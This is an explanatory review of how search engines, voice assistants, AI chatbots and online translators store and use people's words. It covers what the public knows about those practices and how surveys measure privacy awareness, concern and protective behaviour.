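# Public awareness of privacy and data-security risks in search engines, voice assistants and AI chatbots

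## What happens to words given to these services, and how awareness is measured

To answer a person, search engines, voice assistants and AI chatbots send the person's words to a company's computers. The company may then store the words, let staff read them, or use them to build other products. Researchers have studied how much the public knows about this, whether people who know more take more care, and whether people think the law and the privacy settings protect them well enough. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, but some comes from interviews, usage records and experiments.

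Many people use these services, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 49% said they use AI chatbots, 35% had a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo, and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another 10% were not sure whether they had read one, so some people cannot say which of these services they use. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day. ChatGPT is the most widely used, by 44% of adults, followed by Google's Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%) and Anthropic's Claude (6%).

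One adult in five told Pew that they use chatbots for medical advice, so a health worry is a realistic example. Someone might write or say, "My father had Huntington's disease and my hands have started to shake." Huntington's is an inherited brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. What happens to the sentence depends on which service receives it.

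### Typed into Google

If the person has signed in to a Google account and the Search Services History setting is on, Google saves the sentence in that history. Google has been rolling out the setting during 2026 to replace Web & App Activity for its search products. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the history can include the query, the results the person views, any AI-generated answer, the recording of a spoken search, the ads they click, the type of device and a rough location. Google Translate saves to the same history, so pasting the sentence into the translator for a relative abroad can put it there too.

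Google copied each user's latest choice for Web & App Activity to the new Search Services History setting, according to its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Anyone who had left the old setting on now has the new one on, whether or not they have heard of it, and few users will have made a fresh decision about it.

How long the record lasts may depend on the age of the account. 9to5Google (2020) reported that from June 2020 Google set new accounts to delete this activity after 18 months, while existing accounts stayed on "keep until you delete". An account opened in 2012 may therefore keep the record indefinitely if nobody has changed the setting since.

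Google uses the history to train generative AI models, and human reviewers, some from outside contractors, may read queries and AI answers. Google first disconnects the data from the account and runs filters meant to remove identifying details. It keeps the training data for up to four years. Switching the setting off stops Google from saving future searches to the account or training on them, unless the user sends feedback. Google can still use searches already in the history until the user deletes them or they expire.

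### Spoken to Alexa

An Echo speaker listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", by matching sound patterns on the device. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the speaker sends nothing to the company until it detects that word or someone presses a button. It then streams audio, starting a fraction of a second before the wake word, to Amazon's cloud, where software transcribes it. Sometimes the speaker mistakes another sound, such as the name "Alex" or a voice on television, for the wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes a second check in the cloud that ends the stream if it fails to confirm the wake word, but by then the speaker has already sent some audio.

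Owners of three Echo models could once avoid this by having their speech processed on the device. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon would withdraw the option on 28 March 2025 and move those customers to a setting called "don't save recordings". Under that setting, Amazon deletes the recording after handling the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days. Other customers can choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, which is consistent with an older Wccftech article, *Alexa Keeps Your Recordings Indefinitely Unless Manually Deleted*, because the deletion is optional.

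Deleting a recording doesn't delete everything that came from it. If the person also asked Alexa for a reminder to ring a neurologist, the reminder remains after the recording is deleted. Amazon also trains its models on customers' interactions, and may keep using a trained model after deleting the data used to train it.

Amazon employees listen to some of the recordings. Fortune (2019) described employees who transcribed requests and fed them back into the software, and quoted a spokesperson who said this involved "an extremely small number of interactions". In autumn 2026 Amazon still described an "extremely small sample". Outside developers who build add-ons for Alexa, called skills, can receive the text of a request but never the recording. When a request doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send its content to several skills and then launch the one it judges best able to respond.

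### Typed to a chatbot

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, training on chats is on by default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that users can opt out in Settings, under Data controls, by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". Opting out doesn't delete anything, and if the user later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Voice mode has a separate switch, and so does memory, which carries details from one conversation to the next. A person who has opted out of training may therefore still find ChatGPT bringing up their father's illness a month later. Temporary chats aren't used for training or memory, though OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

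The other large chatbots work in broadly similar ways, but with different numbers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives the rules for Gemini, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives those for Claude, and a Microsoft support article gives those for Copilot. The table shows the consumer versions as the companies described them in 2026.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats unless the user objects | Where to object | How long the company keeps chats | Source |
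| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | "Improve the model for everyone" | Up to 30 days for temporary chats; saved chats stay after an opt-out | OpenAI |
| Gemini | Yes | "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off | Google |
| Claude | Yes | Model improvement setting | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if training is on; within 30 days of deletion, chats leave back-end storage | Anthropic |
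| Copilot | Yes, outside a few countries | Model training setting | 18 months | Microsoft |

Human review is harder to avoid than training. Once a reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes their own copy. Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review of Copilot conversations. Both companies tell users not to enter anything confidential, and Microsoft lists health status as something to leave out. The same article describes Copilot Health, a feature designed to take in users' health information and wearable data, so users may find the advice confusing.

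Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, but Microsoft may use Copilot conversation history to personalise ads if the user's ad and personalisation settings both allow it.

### The Stanford study of chatbot policies

Almost nobody puts these rules together from the original documents, but a Stanford team did so for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The team read 28 documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), which by one estimate account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They collected each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find whatever else a user would see. They then coded the text by hand, using a scheme drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

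Their main finding is that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. This was new for Anthropic, which until September 2025 used only the chats of people who had opted in. Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October to choose a setting, after which they had to choose one to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). King and colleagues reasonably count the new arrangement as an opt-out default, but a pop-up that every user must answer gives more notice than a switch deep in a settings menu.

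The evidence for the Amazon finding is thin. The company's written policies did not mention AI training, and the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models. They list Amazon as "Not Specified" in their summary table but count it among the six in their text. The text and table also differ on whether Google offered a clear opt-out. In 2026 Google does offer one, a setting called Keep Activity that stops training on future chats when turned off.

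King and colleagues reported several other results that bear on what the public could be expected to know. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely, and four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Business customers' chats are typically excluded from training by default, whereas ordinary consumers must find the setting to opt out. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The rules were also scattered, and the team had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. They also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone", which they think plays on users' guilt. The label is a problem for survey researchers too, since a person could have seen it many times without recognising it as a privacy setting.

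The study covers what companies wrote, which could differ from what they do. Company policies also change. In May 2025 Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, but its current article lists uploaded images and files among the data it trains on, after steps to de-identify them. The study's main finding still holds. In late September 2026 Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots train on consumer chats by default, and James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations to improve their responses. Meta's rules vary by country, with a way to object in the European Union, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026).

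Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a short article about the study's findings, quotes lead author Jennifer King, who answered "Absolutely yes" when a reporter asked whether users should worry about their privacy.

### Memorisation and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a mass of text, without storing each sentence as a record. Most of what the model learns is general, such as how sentences about illness tend to run. It can also memorise some passages, meaning that it can reproduce them nearly word for word when someone supplies the opening. Text that recurs many times in the training data is the most likely to be memorised, so a single remark about shaking hands is unlikely to be.

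Microsoft tells Copilot users that its models learn general relationships in language and do not memorise specific conversations, and that it filters and tests against accidental reproduction. King and colleagues point to research in which models repeated personal data, either by accident or because an attacker extracted it, and to safeguards that attackers have repeatedly bypassed. Microsoft describes the purpose of training and its usual result, while the researchers describe the exceptions. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk that a model will reproduce a particular sentence, because it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data, but King and colleagues cite work that puts the risk above zero. Deleting data after training does not remove the risk. Anthropic, for example, says explicitly that a user's data stays in models it has already trained.

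Sensitive facts can be inferred from a conversation even if the model has not memorised it. The person in the example never said "I may have a fatal genetic disease", but anyone who knows how Huntington's is inherited can work that out, and can also work out that the person's siblings, who typed nothing, face the same odds. A filter that removes names and phone numbers would not prevent either inference. King and colleagues make the same point about HIV: a conversation may disclose both that someone has it and that they caught it by injecting drugs, which is much more than a ticked box on a form would reveal. People tend to give chatbots this sort of detail because the chatbot replies and they go on explaining.

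### Four things a survey can measure

Survey researchers often use "privacy awareness" to mean different things, which matters when comparing results. In the loose sense, awareness is knowing that a data practice or risk exists, while in the stricter sense it includes knowing how the practice works. Privacy concern is how worried a person says they are, whether or not they understand the practice. Protective behaviour is anything a person does to limit exposure, such as leaving out details, deleting history or changing a setting. Perceived adequacy of safeguards is how well a person thinks laws, companies and technical controls protect their data.

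Concern, knowledge and actual protection can easily occur without one another. Someone who believes that an Echo sends every conversation in the house to Amazon is highly concerned but, by Amazon's account of the wake word, mistaken. An office worker on a ChatGPT Business account has their data excluded from training by default and may never have thought about it. When 71% of Pew's respondents said that wider use of AI would make their personal information less secure, they were expressing concern, and the figure does not measure how many of them could find the setting that turns training off.

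### Four ways to ask

Take one fact, that human reviewers may read some Gemini chats, and put it to people in different forms.

"Have you heard that company staff may read some chatbot conversations?" is the easiest kind of question to say yes to. People may do so because they half remember a headline or don't want to seem ignorant. Asking it also informs them, so later questions about the same thing no longer measure what they already knew.

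People can correctly answer yes to a question like "Do you think it is possible that company staff could read your conversations?" out of general suspicion. Someone who assumes the worst of every technology company will also say yes when asked about a practice that no company has ever adopted. Researchers can detect this by including a few questions about made-up practices. Without them, a high share of yes answers may reflect distrust more than knowledge.

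*True or false: if you delete a Gemini chat, Google deletes every copy of it.* (False, if a reviewer has read it.) A factual test comes closest to awareness in the strict sense, but guessing inflates the score. Suppose a share k of respondents know the answer and everyone else picks at random among m options. The share who answer correctly, c, will then be about

c = k + (1 − k)/m

If 20% of people know the answer to a two-option question and the rest guess, about 60% will answer correctly. A "don't know" option reduces guessing, though confident people will still guess more than cautious ones.

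The correct answer to a survey question can also change. The statement "Anthropic trains Claude on your chats unless you object" was false in the summer of 2025 and true by that October, so a person relying on a careful reading of the policy in June would answer wrongly in November. A factual score therefore means little without the month of fieldwork.

Survey questions such as "How well informed are you about what chatbots do with your data?" measure people's confidence, and on their own are weak evidence of what people know. People have no common scale for "fairly well informed", and someone who has never seen the list of exceptions on OpenAI's help page can't know what they have missed. Self-ratings are useful alongside a factual test, because the gap between the two shows how accurately people judge their own knowledge.

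### Who answers, and how precisely

Surveys also differ in how they choose respondents. For a probability panel, researchers recruit members at random, for instance by drawing home addresses, so that every adult in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew's American Trends Panel is one example. Many people refuse the invitation, and researchers then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. For a quota sample, a polling company takes volunteers, usually from an online panel, until it has the right number of people in each group, such as women, over-65s and northerners. The group totals resemble the country's, but the people within each group volunteered and were not selected at random. A convenience sample is made up of whoever was easiest to reach, such as a lecturer's students, workers on a paid task site or people who followed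 a link on social media.

The difference matters for this subject because volunteers on online panels use the internet a great deal and have already agreed to give personal details in return for small payments. They probably know more about data practices than the average person and mind them less. The least confident users, who may have the most to lose, are the hardest to recruit through these panels.

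Random selection also allows researchers to calculate a margin of error. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for Pew's 49% of 5,119 adults is about 1.4 percentage points. Weighting widens it somewhat. If weighting raised the variance by half, for example, the margin would be 1.7 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people, and estimates for subgroups quickly become imprecise. The 6% of adults who use Claude make up roughly 307 people in Pew's sample. A question asked only of them would have a margin of at least 5.6 points for an answer near 50%, before weighting.

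The margin-of-error formula covers error from chance in who is sampled, but not from question wording. Pew Research Center's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, far more than chance would explain, but the question changed in between. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The growth is surely real, though its exact size is less certain. Researchers often print a margin of error for quota and convenience samples too, but the formula has no proper basis there because nobody knows each person's chance of being in the sample.

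People's wish to look careful also distorts survey answers. Most people know they are supposed to read privacy policies, check their settings and think before they type, and some will report doing so when they haven't. This tends to inflate figures for protective behaviour, and probably those for "have you heard of" questions. The effect is usually stronger when a live interviewer asks the questions than when people fill in a form alone. Researchers can reduce it by opening a question with a line such as "Many people never get round to changing these settings". They can also list a few made-up settings alongside the real ones and count how many respondents say they have changed them.

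## Surveys of people who use search engines and online translators

In early 2012 Google was introducing a privacy policy that let it combine signed-in users' activity on its search engine, Gmail and YouTube into one profile. *Search Engine Use 2012* (Purcell, Brenner and Rainie, 2012) reported what Americans thought of this kind of tracking, based on Pew's interviews with 2,253 US adults between 20 January and 19 February. Among those who were online, 91% used search engines, and 83% of search users relied mainly on Google.

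When asked about a search engine that keeps track of searches and uses them to personalise later results, 73% of search users said they would not be okay with it and 23% said they would. Of all internet users, 68% objected to targeted advertising and 28% accepted it. Each answer included a reason, so anyone who rejected personalised results also had to agree that they were an invasion of privacy. When the stated drawback was that personalisation might limit the information people see, 65% called it a bad thing. The interviewers described the practice before asking for an opinion, so people who had never heard of query logging could still answer, and the figures are therefore a measure of disapproval and little evidence of what people knew.

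One question came closer to measuring what people knew. Only 38% of internet users said they were generally aware of ways to limit how much a website collects about them. Of this group, 81%, or about 31% of all internet users, said they deleted their web history. It's hard to know which history they deleted, because a browser keeps a list of visited pages on the computer, and Google kept a separate record of people's activity on its servers, then called Web History. Clearing the browser's list doesn't affect Google's record.

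### Private browsing

Many people confuse the same two records when they use private browsing. In a normal window, the browser keeps a list of the pages a person visits, along with cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. In a private window, which Google calls Incognito and Microsoft calls InPrivate, the browser discards both when the session ends but keeps downloaded files and new bookmarks.

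A private window hides the session from the next person to use the computer. The internet provider still carries the traffic, and an employer can still monitor its own network. The website still receives the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies the connection and allows a rough guess at location. Someone who looks up the symptoms of Huntington's disease in a private window on the family laptop hides the search from their family, but if they signed in to Google in that window, Google can still save the search to their account.

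Even Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, overestimated the protection incognito mode offers. He told people who did not want federal and state authorities to track them, "my strong recommendation is to use incognito mode". Cranor and Habib's *Private browsing* cites a 2017 survey in which nearly half of American internet users had tried the mode.

Browsers explain private mode on a page that opens with each new private window. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested whether these explanations work. They paid 460 US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to read one explanation each and then answer questions. They attributed every explanation to an invented browser, Onyx, so that opinions about Google or Apple would not influence the answers. Twelve of the 13 explanations were real texts from six browsers, nearly all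 in their August 2017 versions. The other, a control, promised a mode that "protects your privacy and keeps you safe" without explaining what the mode did.

The questions covered 20 situations involving a man called Brian and his new computer. For 16 of them, the researchers asked the same yes-or-no question twice, once about a normal window and once about a private one. For example, they asked whether two items Brian puts in an online shopping basket will still be there if he closes the browser and comes back. A person who gets both versions wrong misunderstands the web in general, while a person who gets only the private version wrong misunderstands private browsing. The table gives some of the results.

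| Situation | What happens in a private window | Wrong about private window | Wrong about normal window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google links searches to a signed-in user | Still happens | 56.3% | 1.5% |
| New bookmarks remain | Still happens | 46.5% | 25.4% |
| Websites can estimate location | Still happens | 40.2% | 5.2% |
| Employer can track browsing on its network | Still happens | 37.0% | 1.1% |
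| Websites can see the IP address | Still happens | 25.2% | 0.7% |
| Government can track browsing | Still happens | 22.6% | 4.1% |
| Internet provider can track browsing | Still happens | 22.0% | 3.0% |
| Pages appear in the browser's history menu | Stops | 5.2% | 1.1% |

The bookmarks figure is too high because a typing error in the questionnaire led some participants to think the question was about a different browser. The other figures are more reliable. People understood the effects they could see, such as the empty history menu, but misunderstood what happens on other people's computers.

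Guessing could also explain the 22% who were wrong about internet providers, if 56% knew the answer and the rest guessed. But over half the participants were wrong about signed-in searches, which guessing alone would rarely produce in a group this size, so many of them must have held the false belief. Their written explanations support this. The most common, given by 144 people, was that private mode doesn't save search history, which is true of the browser but doesn't affect what Google saves. One woman had searched for something in private mode and later found that Google did not complete the phrase for her. She concluded that Google had not saved the search, though it probably had.

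The explanations helped very little. Wu and colleagues scored each person on the 14 situations where the right answer did not depend on the browser or the context. Readers of the empty control text got 10.4 right on average. Readers of Chrome's new text got 11.1, and readers of its previous text got 11.3. None of the other ten texts did significantly better than the control.

A single sentence could still affect what readers believed. On desktop, Mozilla warned Firefox users that an employer or internet provider could still know what pages they visited, and 5.9% of readers believed that private mode stops tracking by internet providers. On phones, Mozilla left out the warning and advertised "tracking protection", meaning protection from advertising trackers, and 37.1% of readers believed that private mode stops tracking by internet providers. Only about 35 people read each text, so these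 percentages represent roughly 2 and 13 people. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers of Chrome's text were more likely than the control group to miss that private browsing reduces targeted advertising, perhaps because so much of the text was about what the mode fails to hide.

In some ways this was a best case for the browsers, since the researchers paid people to read a page that most users probably skip. The participants also earned money online, and 80% of them used private browsing on a desktop computer at least some of the time. I expect the general public would do worse. Technical training made no significant difference to the scores, and people who spent more of their browsing time in private mode were less sure of their answers.

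*Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, a later interview study, had similar findings. Its 20 participants, who had varied backgrounds, explained how they thought the mode worked, criticised the explanations in Brave, Firefox and Chrome, and designed better ones. Most misunderstood private browsing, and the study attributed this partly to browser interfaces that broke well-established design guidelines.

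### Seeing the record on Google's My Activity page

Google's My Activity page could correct the confusion between the browser's history and Google's own record. Since 2016, signed-in users have been able to use it to view and delete their searches, videos and map lookups, or turn collection off. *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers of 153 Americans before and after they visited the page. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a site where volunteers take part in research for pay. All had held a Google account for more than three years and used Search, Maps and YouTube. The researchers never saw anyone's searches, because a browser extension displayed them on the participant's own machine.

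Participants were more likely to know that Google collects data in general than that it had stored particular items. When asked about Google's data collection, 75% said they were at least somewhat aware that it collects data on how people use its services, and only 4% were not at all aware. Only 36% had ever visited My Activity. The extension then showed each person up to nine items from their own record and asked, for each, whether they had known that Google stored it. For searches made in the previous two weeks, 61% said yes, compared with 44% for YouTube activity from 18 months earlier.

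About a third of participants said the page held more data than they had expected, and one remarked, "It's an awful lot of my life on that page". They knew more about why Google collected the data, with 80% naming targeted advertising and 71% a more personalised service. But 39% also thought Google collected it to sell, a reason Google does not give on its help pages. That answer may reflect general distrust more than anything participants had read.

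After seeing Google's My Activity page, 40% of participants were less concerned about Google's data collection, 45% were as concerned as before and 15% were more concerned. While 29% said they benefited from the collection more often, 10% said less often. Farke and colleagues suggest that seeing the record, and the delete button beside it, gives people a sense of control. They also point out that the page doesn't describe any risks. My Activity lists what a person did but not what Google has inferred from it, so a search for a neurologist looks like any other entry, such as a search for a football score or a recipe.

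I'd treat the fall in concern with some caution, because there was no comparison group and people answered the same questions twice within a session of about 26 minutes. The paper also reports that participants who started out extremely concerned were 303 times more likely to reduce their concern than those who started out not at all concerned, but the latter had no room to go lower. Judging by the order of the categories in the regression table, the number seems to mean that people who were very concerned before the visit were more likely to be concerned after it as well. The simple counts, which don't depend on this model, do show more people becoming less concerned than more concerned.

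Only 153 of the 447 people who qualified finished the study, which asked them to install an extension. There is no clear sign that this request drove away the most private people, since those who finished scored about the same on a standard questionnaire about privacy concern as everyone the researchers screened.

Half of the participants had no strategy for limiting data collection before the study, and one said that "whatever information Google gets they get". Eleven percent used private windows, which keep searches out of My Activity only while the person is signed out. Only three people said that they deleted information.

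Afterwards, 37% said they would change a setting, 37% said they would not and 26% were unsure. In addition, 26% said they would use Google's products differently. (The paper's abstract gives 25% for changes to settings and behaviour together, which doesn't match the results.) Participants stated these intentions after spending half an hour on the subject with researchers, and nobody checked whether they changed their settings. The people whose concern had risen were much more likely to plan to use Google differently, but there were only 23 of them. Some participants were influenced by one kind of entry. One planned to go back and delete things after noticing medical searches on the list and feeling uncomfortable that Google had kept them.

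### AI answers in search

Search engines now answer questions as well as list pages, and people include more personal detail in a question than in a few keywords. A student writing an essay could search for "Huntington's symptoms", but "My father had Huntington's and my hands shake, should I get tested?" includes the searcher's family history and a possible symptom. Google can save either query in the same search history.

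Surveys have measured the use of these tools better than people's understanding of them. In the US, 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, and Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 42% use chatbots to search for information. These figures show how many people are exposed but not how many know that the tools record their questions.

The closest thing to a measure of users' knowledge comes from a commercial poll. Martin's *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* describes a survey of more than 1,000 people by Exploding Topics, a website about trends. Exploding Topics put the later questions only to the roughly 72% who used AI tools at least once a month, and 57% of this group had tried AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. It asked this group whether they knew that website owners could see the exact prompts people type into AI Mode through Search Console, Google's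 reporting tool for site owners. About 42% said they knew, 53% said they did not and 5% were unsure. Among over-60s, 70% did not know.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Exploding Topics belongs to Semrush, which sells tools to marketers who want their sites to appear in AI answers, and the article ends with an advertisement for those tools. The 42% is probably too high, as answers to "were you aware" questions tend to be. It also concerns what site owners can see, not how long Google keeps a question or who at Google may read it. The My Activity study is a better guide to those matters, although it is older and covers ordinary search. If four in ten long-standing users did not know, or weren't sure, that Google had stored a search from the past fortnight, I see no reason to think people know more about a newer product.

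### Online translators

People are even less likely to expect a translator to keep records, although the companies have long had reason to keep the text. Kamocki and O'Regan (2016) described the business model of free online translators as translation in exchange for data, which the provider can use to improve its system and for commercial purposes.

*Machine translation in society* (Nunes Vieira, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest general survey of users in this section, of 1,200 UK residents questioned through Prolific between 8 and 30 July 2019. The sample matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity but was better educated than the UK population. Of these respondents, 911 had used an automatic translator, nearly always Google Translate. Most used it for leisure, but 23% had used one for an email or message, and 2% had used one when they needed urgent help or were in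 a serious situation, such as in hospital or at a police station.

When asked whether using a translator posed any risk, 77% of users said no. This doesn't show that they are unconcerned about the privacy of what they translate, because the researchers deliberately left the kind of risk open and most people probably thought about wrong translations. Of the 211 who did see a risk, 41% chose reputation as the kind of risk, 33% chose studies, and smaller numbers chose professional, financial, medical or legal risks. Confidentiality was not a listed option, so anyone worried about it would have had to choose "Other", which 26% chose. The answers therefore don't show how many people know that a provider may keep their text.

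In written comments, some users said they preferred an online translator to a person because it was more private. They didn't want to look foolish in front of someone or bother a colleague who spoke the language. A companion paper, *Privacy and everyday users of machine translation* (Vieira, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2022), used the survey and an online forum to distinguish two kinds of privacy. Informational privacy concerns who gets the data, and some users worried about giving a provider their passwords, images or contact details. Relational privacy concerns what other people in one's life find out. Someone who pastes a letter from a clinic into Google Translate to avoid showing it to a bilingual cousin gains relational privacy but may lose some informational privacy. Private browsing involves much the same trade-off, which may be why people misjudge both.

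People sometimes enter other people's information into translators. One participant in the 2019 survey, who had answered that translators posed no risk, described using Google Translate to explain medication to a Polish patient and ask about her pain, on a ward where nobody else spoke Polish. Today that conversation could be saved in the phone owner's Google history, alongside their own searches.

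Between 23 February and 7 April 2024, Nunes Vieira (2024) used Prolific to survey 2,520 people in health and social care, legal and emergency services and the police for *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*. Of these, 33% had used machine translation in their jobs. The real share may be a little higher, because 998 people (40%) reported work use in the first questionnaire but only 829 gave usable answers to the second. Those who used it often did so on their own devices and through the public website, which Nunes Vieira calls a significant risk to privacy and information security, and few had heard machine translation mentioned in their training. The Chartered Institute of Linguists, which published the report, represents professional translators among others and has an interest in the subject, but the remark about privacy follows from how people said they used the tools.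 The survey covered only staff, so it doesn't show what patients and suspects knew about where their words were going.

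## Surveys of people who own voice assistants

Smart speakers usually don't tell owners what data the company has kept, so owners who want to know must check an app or website. Most surveys of what owners know about this stored data were conducted in 2019 and 2020, when the speakers were still becoming more common in American and British homes.

### Playing owners their own recordings

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February of that year. They recruited through Mechanical Turk and accepted only people who had owned a speaker for at least a month and used it at least 30 times. The advertisement invited people to a study about smart speakers and did not mention privacy.

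The researchers first asked participants what they thought happened to the audio after the assistant answered. At the time, both companies kept recordings until the owner deleted them, which 48.3% of participants knew. Another 41.4% thought the company saved the audio only temporarily, 4.3% thought it saved nothing, and 6.0% were unsure. People guessing at random would have chosen "saves nothing" about as often as the other answers, but few did, so most of the 41.4% probably believed that recordings expired.

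Only 44.0% of the owners surveyed knew of the web page where they could see their past recordings and transcripts. Of those 51 people, 28 (24% of the whole sample) knew that they could also delete recordings there. Nine people had ever deleted any. These figures are probably too high for ordinary owners, because people tend to answer yes to "did you know" questions, and the survey's advertisement mentioned questions about "a few specific interactions", which hinted that the interactions had been stored.

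Next, participants listened to their own recordings. A browser extension they had installed used their login to fetch the list of recordings that Amazon or Google held, then picked one at random and played it. The participant said who was speaking, whether the speaker had meant to address the device, and how acceptable it would be for the company to keep the recording for various periods or use it for various purposes. Each participant answered these questions about five recordings. The researchers never received the audio.

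Owners who are asked "Are you comfortable with Amazon storing your recordings?" have to imagine what Amazon has stored. One may think of an argument in the kitchen and another of a hundred requests for the weather. Few could remember what their recordings actually contain, since the extension found a median of 1,850 per person. Playing a real recording gives people something specific to judge, and choosing it at random keeps them from judging only the recordings they remember.

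At the end of the survey, 71.7% of participants said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, but 44.8% had wanted to delete at least one of the five recordings. Only 53.5% of the recordings were mainly of the participant. About a third were of someone else in the household, often a child, and one participant was "kind of shocked to hear my son's voice". More than 10% were unintentional, such as noise, television or conversation not meant for the device.

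Participants found it acceptable for the company to keep 90.8% of the recordings for a week, but only 57.7% for a year. They found it unacceptable to keep 47.4% of them forever. In the paper's introduction, this figure is over half, which doesn't match the detailed results. Participants objected to a company employee checking the recording in 31.3% of cases and to a computer program doing so in 15.3%. The public did not yet know that Amazon employees were listening to recordings.

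The method improves the answers about preferences more than those about knowledge, because the knowledge questions came before the recordings. It also puts some people off. One participant called installing the extension a "bigger leap of trust" than using a Google speaker, and the owners most concerned about privacy may have refused. Even a random sample of 116 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

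The participants controlled the device, and 71.6% of them believed that nobody else at home could access the recordings. The researchers calculated that up to 27.6% of all participants might be confused about this, because someone else in the household had the speaker's app.

### What British owners knew

YouGov asked British owners similar questions in 2019, a month after news broke that staff at Amazon, Apple and Google listened to recordings. The table compares the two surveys.

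| What the owner knew | US owners (Malkin and colleagues) | British owners (YouGov) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company stores what people say | 48.3% (indefinitely) | 63% (in the maker's cloud) |
| Owners can get access to the recordings | 44.0% | 41% |
| Owners can delete the recordings | 24% | 21% |

The figures in the top row differ mainly because YouGov asked whether the company stored commands, while the American researchers also asked for how long. About 90% of the American participants, who earned money online and had a median age of 34, thought the company saved the audio for at least a while, but only about half knew how long it was kept. Among British owners, 70% thought their commands were saved somewhere, including 7% who thought the speaker itself kept them. Another 12% thought the speaker kept no record of a command after carrying it out, and 16% did not know.

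The lower rows are surprisingly close for two surveys with such different samples and wording. In both countries, only about one owner in four or five knew that they could delete a recording. Among the British owners who thought their commands were saved, 52% answered "don't know" when asked about deletion, which suggests that most had never looked for a way to delete them. YouGov's article doesn't give the number of owners who answered, so readers can't calculate a margin of error from it. The recent news may also have raised the 63%.

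YouGov also asked owners whether someone with their recordings could work out who they were, and 57% said no, while 22% said yes. Whether this is possible depends on what the owner has said. In Germany, Amazon mistakenly sent a man 1,700 recordings from a stranger's Alexa, and journalists at the magazine *c't* used them to identify the stranger and the woman he lived with.

### Worry about who is listening

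*Privacy and smart speakers* (Lutz and Newlands, 2021) measured concern and behaviour, not knowledge. Lutz and Newlands surveyed 367 people in the UK through Prolific, starting in late October 2019, and focused on the 336 who used an Amazon Echo or a Google Home. More than half of the sample had a degree.

The researchers asked how concerned people were about seven threats to their privacy: other members of the household, strangers such as hackers, the speaker itself, the manufacturer, contractors who review recordings, outside developers of add-ons, and the government. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very high concern), Echo users averaged 3.14 for both contractors and developers, but only 1.69 for household members. Google Home users gave similar answers. The question described each item as a privacy risk, which probably raised all the scores, and the contractors had been in the news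 that year.

Owners worried least about the people they live with, although the American survey suggests that many misjudge what those people can hear. Some of this calm is reasonable, since a speaker usually sits in a shared room. But most respondents probably controlled the account. A teenager or a partner without the password might answer differently, and neither survey sought them out.

People also reported how often they did 16 things that could protect their privacy, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The answers fell into three groups.

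| Kind of protective behaviour | Examples | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Switching off, unplugging, muting or covering the speaker | 1.76 |
| Data | Reviewing or deleting recordings, changing the password | 1.64 |
| Social | Speaking quietly, avoiding sensitive topics near the speaker | 1.44 |

The most common privacy measure was switching the speaker off when it was not in use, but 51% of respondents never did this, and 72% never switched it off during serious or private conversations. Some people who do switch it off may be doing so to save electricity.

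Only 18.6% of the American owners described taking any step to protect their privacy, far fewer than the 49% of British owners who switched the speaker off at least occasionally. Malkin and colleagues asked an open question, which misses measures people have forgotten, while Lutz and Newlands supplied a list, which reminds people of what they do but also encourages them to overreport. The true share is probably between the two.

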